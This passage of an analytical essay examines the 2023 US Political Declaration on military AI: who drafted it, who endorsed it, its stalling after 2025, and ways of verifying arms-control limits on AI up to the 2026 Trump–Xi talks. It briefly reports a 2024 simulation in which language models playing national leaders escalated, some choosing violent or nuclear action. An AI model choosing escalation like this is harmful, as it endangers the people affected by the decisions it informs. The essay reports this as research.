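*Rules of Engagement*, a profile of Horowitz by his own university, the University of Pennsylvania, credits him with writing the Declaration while he was a deputy assistant secretary of defense. He did not yet hold that post when the Declaration was launched in February 2023. He was then the first director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which handled policy on AI and autonomy. His CV lists him at the Pentagon from April 2022 to August 2024, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapons policymaker departs for academia* dates his promotion to July 2023.

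The claim that Horowitz alone wrote the Declaration is also doubtful. Steene and Jenks credit civilian and military officials at the Pentagon and the State Department, along with allies and partners, and Horowitz himself called the Declaration a collaboration across the US government. He may well have drafted much of the February text, since his office was responsible for the subject, but other governments helped negotiate the November wording. He is most safely described as one of the Declaration's main architects.

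Despite his role, the Declaration only partly overlaps with his and Scharre's 2021 report for CNAS. Three of the report's thirteen measures are clearly present: promoting norms, agreeing on a written code that need not be legally binding, and having leaders insist on testing. Two more appear in a weaker form: endorsers release some information about what they do, though not necessarily about testing, and they hold talks, though mostly among friendly governments. The pledge on nuclear launch appeared only in the February text.

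The other seven are absent:

- unofficial dialogues between experts
- common testing standards
- joint civilian research on safety
- visible marking of autonomous systems
- off-limits areas
- an incidents agreement
- a ban on uncrewed nuclear-armed bombers and submarines

Several of these were meant for encounters between rival forces, such as two drones meeting over disputed water. The Declaration deals instead with how each state runs its own military. It could still prevent some accidents, since a well-tested drone is less likely to open fire by mistake. But it gives a commander no way to tell whether another country's drone fired on orders, which was one of the main concerns in the 2021 report.

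The Declaration has less in common with Scharre and Lamberth's 2022 study, which advised states to look for narrow uses of AI that they could clearly limit. It covers all military AI without limiting any of it. It is therefore more a confidence-building measure than a form of arms control, and a modest one, because the states with most reason to mistrust each other have not all joined.

The Declaration's text draws more clearly on earlier government documents. Steene and Jenks derive measure D from the Pentagon's 2020 principle on equity and illustrate measure C with the reviews under Directive 3000.09. The nuclear clause closely followed the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Horowitz and Scharre had also cited the 2020 principles as a precedent, so CNAS and the Pentagon were drawing on common material. Horowitz probably brought ideas from his research into government, but no public account of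 the drafting traces any line of the Declaration to a CNAS report.

### Arguments over non-binding rules

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, attacked the Declaration at once. One of the coalition's officials called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine work towards a treaty. By then a clear majority of the states at the Geneva talks wanted binding rules, but the talks run by consensus, so a few objectors could block such rules.

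In written answers to Breaking Defense in March 2023, the State Department said treaty negotiations would probably fail because states in Geneva still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what problem they were trying to solve. It wanted states to first clarify what the existing laws of war require of autonomous weapons, which it said any treaty would need anyway. It also argued that voluntary practices could take effect immediately and cover uses of AI other than weapons.

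The point about scope is strong, since the Geneva talks did not cover intelligence software or decision aids. The point about disagreement is weaker, because states often settle definitions by negotiating. The United States was also among those opposing a binding agreement, so it was partly predicting the result of its own policy.

Depp (2023) defended the Declaration in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral*, the first of his two Lawfare articles. He argued that voluntary norms do not rule out a treaty, could serve as a blueprint for one, and can keep pace with the technology better than a treaty can. Charlie Dunlap, a retired Air Force general and military lawyer, had objected that the United States should not accept limits that international law does not require, because they might hamper its commanders. Depp replied that the Declaration's practices make weapons better,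 since a weapon that behaves unpredictably is of little use.

That is a good answer to Dunlap, but it creates a difficulty for the Declaration's supporters. If the practices are in every army's interest, armies should adopt many of them without a pledge. Depp came close to conceding this in 2024, writing that an agreement among states that already agree just records an existing norm. A pledge could still help governments apply the practices if they lack expertise, and it could make it more awkward for a later government to drop them.

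In April 2023 he judged the Declaration a good start overall but thought it could "die on the vine" because the United States had released it alone. By March 2024 he considered that problem largely solved. He wanted Washington to recruit more countries, especially Norway, which is a NATO ally, and the Philippines, where the United States hoped to base autonomous systems.

### Who signed

Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. Depp counts 31 original signatories, apparently because he left out the United States. Later that month, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), published by the Pentagon's news service, reported 47. The South China Morning Post reported that 45 countries had joined the United States, for a total of 46. These last two counts probably come from slightly different dates,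 since new states were signing within days of one another.

Horowitz said on 9 January 2024 that 51 states, including the United States, had endorsed the declaration. The number reached 54 by March and 58 by 27 November 2024. More than half of the endorsers in March were European, but the list also included Libya, Malawi and Singapore. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea never joined.

Sources differ on whether Israel signed the declaration, possibly because it signed between March and November 2024. Israel is missing from the list that the U.S. State Department (2023) published in November 2023, and Depp wrote in March 2024 that it had not signed, but the University of Pennsylvania includes it among the 58 signatories. Ukraine was also missing from the 2023 list but was listed a year later.

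### The March 2024 meeting

The endorsers held their first plenary outside Washington on 19 and 20 March 2024. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use* (2024) reports 161 participants from 60 countries. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) lists 46 of the countries as endorsers and 14 as observers, so eight of the 54 endorsers did not attend.

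They set up three working groups to spend a year on how to apply the measures:

- **Assurance**, under the United States and Bahrain, took defined uses, testing and safeguards.
- **Accountability**, under Canada and Portugal, took care, auditing and training.
- **Oversight**, under Austria, took legal reviews, senior oversight and bias.

Much of the agenda came from the Pentagon, whose staff demonstrated an online toolkit for checking AI projects against its principles. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said the process was valuable because governments could discuss their difficulties with each other in private. Privacy probably made officials more candid, but it left outsiders with little evidence of whether any military changed its practices.

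Austria's record is some evidence against the charge that the Declaration undermined a treaty. Austria, one of the leading supporters of a treaty, had called for negotiations on a binding agreement since 2018 and continued to do so after it took over a working group. In November 2026 it was one of seven countries proposing treaty talks. The Declaration may still have helped other governments argue that a treaty was unnecessary.

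### After the change of government in Washington

The United States remained active until the end of the Biden administration. In September 2024 it joined about 60 countries in endorsing a "blueprint for action" at the second REAIM summit, in Seoul. China refused, mainly because of a passage on human involvement in nuclear decisions, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Two months later China reached an understanding with the United States on the same subject, so its objection in Seoul may have been more about the setting than the principle.

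The Declaration process stopped in 2025 under President Trump. The endorsers had planned to meet again that year, but Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (July 2026) reports only one known plenary and describes the American effort as suspended. The working groups therefore seem to have stopped meeting too.

It is less clear whether the United States still supports the declaration. The Trump administration appears to have neither withdrawn nor reaffirmed the US endorsement. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and accepts "any lawful use" of the technology. That standard overlaps with measure B but leaves out most of the others. The United States had also committed to lead the discussions and promote the measures abroad, but it has stopped doing both. The endorsement now seems to have little practical effect, even if it formally stands.

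The administration has opposed UN work on the subject more openly. It voted against two resolutions that the General Assembly adopted in December 2025. The first, from the Netherlands and South Korea, arranged three days of informal talks on military AI, and the second, from Austria, urged states to finish their work on autonomous weapons. The United States had supported an earlier version of the first resolution but now objected that the UN might create a "global governance regime" with central control over AI and over American forces. The United States did not attend the talks, held in Geneva in June 2026, though Russia did after also voting against the first resolution.

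Support for voluntary principles fell as well. At the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI*, citing Reuters. The signatories included Canada, France, Germany, Britain and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters story carried by Dawn. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear falling behind adversaries that have none.

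The following week, Horowitz, by then back at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, published *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. They argued that middle powers such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain should keep the REAIM summits going without worrying about how much the great powers take part. They proposed saving part of the Declaration's work by having the summits take over its capacity-building, meaning practical help for armed forces that want to use AI safely. Horowitz and Kahn had worked together on confidence-building measures since 2020.

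The proposal is feasible, since middle powers created REAIM and Kenya has agreed to host the next summit in April 2027. It would suit countries that are buying military AI but have few specialists to test it. However, the middle powers would have to replace the Pentagon, which supplied much of the expertise in 2024. They also can't do much by themselves about a clash between American and Chinese drones, the kind of accident that Horowitz and Scharre set out to prevent in 2021.

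Efforts to reach a treaty have not overtaken the voluntary approach. On 21 November 2026, the review conference of the UN weapons convention agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, after Russia rejected the word "negotiate" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026; Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026).

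## Checking compliance: from the 2022 options to talks with China

A government that limits its military AI only while its rivals do the same needs a way to tell whether they still are. Outsiders can't see a weapon's software, so a "smart" missile can look just like a "dumb" one. Software can also be changed quickly. A government could show inspectors a drone that waits for a human order and, after they leave, load a different program onto every drone it owns.

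In 2022 Scharre and Lamberth suggested four ways to make compliance easier to check: inspect the software, limit features that outsiders can see, set rules for how machines behave, or control the chips.

### Inspecting the software

Outside observers would visit military sites and check that the code in particular systems obeyed the agreement. States have accepted intrusive inspections before, for chemical and nuclear weapons. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gave another example in the Center for Humane Technology's June 2026 podcast *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*. To check compliance with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, an X-ray scanner at a Soviet factory measured the diameter of missiles leaving by rail without revealing the rest of the design, which the Soviets wanted to keep secret.

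Scharre and Lamberth concede that inspectors might learn an AI weapon's vulnerabilities, and they hope for tools that could check what a program does without exposing its code. They worry more that a state could update the software after a visit, which only continuous monitoring or functions built into the hardware could catch. Unless that problem is solved, they consider inspection a weak method even if states agree to it.

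Four years later the tools are still immature. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that arms control is "not prepared" for military AI. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. They point out that inspectors under the 1987 treaty could measure neutrons to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical, and any trained expert could check the reading. Nobody has a comparable measurement for how an AI model will behave in a crisis.

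Even honest governments may therefore not know whether their own systems comply. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, who had five language models play national leaders in a simulation. All five tended to escalate, and most of them sometimes chose violent or nuclear action. Simulations like this are a poor guide to a military system with restricted powers, and those models are now old, but the argument about measurement doesn't depend on the experiment.

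### Limiting what outsiders can see

States could instead limit features that are easy to observe and hard to change, such as size, range or payload. If they feared swarms of small autonomous drones that attack people, a ban on only the autonomous ones would be very hard to check, so Scharre and Lamberth suggest banning all small armed drones, including those a person steers. Cold War treaties similarly limited or banned whole classes of missile, although the real concern was nuclear warheads, because a limit on only the nuclear-armed missiles would have been harder to verify.

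The weakness is that states must also give up weapons that nobody objected to, as they did with some conventional missiles. For small drones, that sacrifice has grown sharply since 2022. Russia and Ukraine both now rely on them, and an army can arm a cheap commercial model in minutes. By Scharre and Lamberth's criteria, a ban today would be unlikely to succeed, because the weapon is valuable, widely deployed and available to almost anyone.

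The method suits weapons that few states own yet. Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 idea of banning uncrewed nuclear-armed bombers is a candidate, but outsiders can't easily see what a bomber carries, so a verifiable ban would probably have to cover all large uncrewed bombers.

### Rules for behaviour

Like the incidents agreement proposed in 2021, this option regulates a machine's behavior, regardless of the code it runs. Scharre and Lamberth suggest the rules might also cover how an armed system signals that it is about to use more force.

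"Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control" compares rules on the observable behaviour of AI systems to the attempt to spare cities from bombing, a discouraging precedent because that restraint collapsed in 1940. It also acknowledges that such rules can't cover activity that rivals never see, and that a software update could change a machine's behaviour overnight.

Governments have made a little progress here. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel could help the two sides explain a collision between drones, but it does not give the drones' operators guidance on how to avoid one.

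### Controlling compute

Controlling compute, the chips and data centres that AI systems run on, is the option that has attracted the most work since 2022. Scharre and Lamberth wrote that states controlling the supply of specialised chips could deny them to others, or that states could agree to restrict very large computing projects if they had a way to observe them. Their precedent was from 2020, when the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the use of American manufacturing equipment.

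They conceded that chip controls have several weaknesses. More efficient methods might let states build capable systems with fewer chips, and countries that lose access to foreign chips may work harder to make their own. The controls also help only if the forbidden military capability needs those chips.

The United States has mostly tried to deny China advanced AI chips, though not consistently. In 2026 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful but second-tier chip. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS wrote that such sales threatened a key American advantage, according to CNAS's *China's AI Rise* (2026). In November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips,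 AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That fits Scharre and Lamberth's warning about domestic production, although Bessent thought China was still many years behind.

Denying chips to a rival is not arms control, because the country doing it accepts no limit on itself. On the Center for Humane Technology podcast, Egan, deputy director of CNAS's technology programme, argued for preparing cooperative chip controls. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. Fist estimated that Nvidia designs about 90 per cent of the world's AI chips and that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of those.

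Egan wants engineers to develop the tools before governments agree on what to limit. She and Fist described four that could work together:

- **Signed records.** Many AI chips have a secure area that can take a digital fingerprint of the program being run and sign it. The owner can then prove a claim about its work without handing over the program.
- **Usage signals.** Power use, activity and running time give some indication of whether a group of chips is training a new model or running a finished one. Early research suggests that monitors can tell the two apart, but not which model a lab is training.
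- **Location checks.** A server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between them.
- **Random inspections.** Fist put the world's stock at about 20 million AI chips. By his group's modelling, some 10,000 inspections a year would give 90 per cent confidence that the chips were where they should be. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 a year for nuclear material.

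These tools are not ready for use between rivals. Existing chips let an owner prove what it chooses to, but don't force it to reveal anything else. Nobody knows where all the chips already sold have gone. Egan thought devices that could resist tampering by a powerful state were "well over a year away", and Fist called a system built from today's features extremely brittle. A new chip design would take at least two years to make up most of the world's compute. Fist believed fewer than 50 people were working on the engineering.

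Egan replies that verification can start out flawed and improve. Some scientists once doubted that instruments could distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, but the monitoring network later detected all six North Korean tests. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors who visited only declared sites, and their agency strengthened its rules after the discovery. The Iraqi case is less comforting, since the programme came to light only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

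Compute monitoring is better suited to agreements on the most advanced AI models than to most limits on weapons, including the weapons that CNAS authors had studied earlier. Records from a data centre might show that a country is training a very large model, but not whether a drone with a small chip on board chooses its own targets. Fujimoto and Benz want monitoring for military systems alone. They suspect that compute is a better indicator of danger in military AI than in AI generally, but they present this as a hypothesis to test.

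Denying China technology may also make verification harder. Egan and her CNAS colleague Michelle Nie favour tighter controls on chipmaking equipment as well. If such controls lead China to rely on chips of its own design, American companies will have less say over which verification features those chips contain, and Beijing would have to agree to build them in.

### Objections to verification

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, doubts that better monitoring makes an agreement easier to reach. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay for *War on the Rocks*, Daley (2026) imagines the United States and China promising to declare every training run above a certain size. To check compliance, each country would want data on the other's chips, networks and workloads. The same data could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military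 work.

Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a government to share less, which leaves its rival less certain. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis can make this worse, because a government must also consider what a rival's future AI might infer from old records. The problem has a precedent in the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

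Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools can make agreements credible without exposing secrets. Cryptography can hide what is in a single report, but Daley is also concerned about the pattern of many reports, which could show how often a laboratory runs experiments even if each report discloses almost nothing. Daley still wants verification systems, but ones that separate the answer about compliance from all other information and let the inspected country check what has left its territory. He admits that it is conjecture whether this can work against a hostile state.

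He also regards training compute as a temporary measure of capability. Some newer models gain abilities by reasoning for longer when people use them, with no new training run to declare.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a more basic objection in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a US research institute. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, and that AI offers nothing suitable to count. The same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could find. (According to a note, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.) They expect China to cheat while American law holds American companies to the rules, and would rather deny China the technology.

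The point about counting is a good argument against a cap on AI as a whole, which Scharre and Lamberth also thought impractical. It is a weak argument against a rule for drone ships or a pledge about nuclear launch, since neither depends on counting. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also requires governments to know where chips go. They cite an alleged scheme to divert chips through Singapore as evidence of weak enforcement, but weak enforcement is as much a problem for denial as for a treaty.

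Their historical argument is harder to answer. The other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew that Germany was violating it and did not act. A government can learn through verification that a rival has cheated and still lack the will to respond. Daley accepts part of this and wants the parties to agree on penalties in advance.

### The nuclear understanding of November 2024

The pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch is a useful test because the United States and China have both made it. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* gives the wording and lists similar statements by Britain, France, Russia, India and Pakistan, but none by Israel or North Korea, the other two nuclear powers.

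Scharre and Lamberth had used this kind of limit as an example of one that an adversary probably couldn't observe. None of their four methods helps much. Nuclear powers are very unlikely to let a rival examine their launch software. A command centre that uses AI can look the same as one that doesn't. Behaviour would prove a violation only when a launch happened, which is too late. An automatic launch system also doesn't need a large data centre, since the Soviet Union reportedly came close to building such a system decades before modern AI chips existed.

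The understanding therefore depends on each government's wish to keep control. That may be enough to prevent a fully automatic launch, which few leaders seem to want. The understanding does less about AI that advises leaders, because the 2024 wording covers only the decision itself. A president who ordered a launch within minutes because of a faulty AI warning would still have complied. American policy is broader. In May 2026 the Trump administration restated that a human would stay "in the loop" both for informing the president's decisions and for carrying them out.

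Two CNAS proposals would build on the understanding. In November 2025 Jacob Stokes, Scharre and Josh Wallin argued in Breaking Defense (*To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*) that Trump and Xi should bring in the other nuclear powers, and that officials should work out the details of "implementation and verification". They did not explain how verification would work, a serious omission given what Scharre had written in 2022.

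Stokes and Daniel Remler emphasized implementation in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (May 2026). They proposed that American and Chinese experts discuss what human control means in practice. Such talks could be useful even without verification. Each side could explain, for example, whether AI filters its warning data and who checks the result. Although false explanations would be hard to detect, honest ones could help the other side see where a mistake might begin.

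Stokes and Remler also wanted to extend the talks to conventional weapons and cyberattacks. They asked what should happen if an AI system attacks the wrong computer network, or if one country's autonomous ship hits another's. Discussing such cases beforehand could help each side tell an accident from an attack. Over time, the talks might produce shared norms based on the principles in the 2023 Declaration.

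To critics who think diplomacy encourages concessions to Beijing, Stokes and Remler replied that it is also a way to deliver firm warnings. Others fear that an agreement would bind the United States more than China, which has a poor record on earlier promises, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity. Stokes and Remler replied that Washington already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can promote responsible behaviour without giving up capabilities. That argument works for talks and for practices that American forces already follow, but not for a real limit, where Chinese cheating could leave the United States worse off.

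### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a possible area for cooperation, but the two leaders did not discuss it in depth. They met three times in 2026 before December. At the May summit they agreed to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

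Xi's visit to Washington in September produced the incident channel and an agreement to establish an AI dialogue, with the next round due in November. Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits. This could include the expert talks on nuclear command that Stokes and Remler wanted, but it doesn't commit either country to them. In July the Arms Control Association had found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to apply the principle of human control.

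The broadest result came from the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. This would extend the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons, as Stokes and Remler had urged, though there is no public evidence that their proposal influenced the agreement.

Bessent's account, carried by AsiaOne from Reuters, leaves unclear which decisions would need human involvement. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. Read strictly, that could rule out existing defences that fire on incoming missiles faster than a person can approve each shot. He then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Almost every armed force already meets that standard, because commanders order major operations. The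 standard would still allow a drone to choose and attack a target without human approval once an operation had begun.

Without an agreed text, neither country can say what would count as a violation, so there is little basis yet for verifying the promise. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the promise would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
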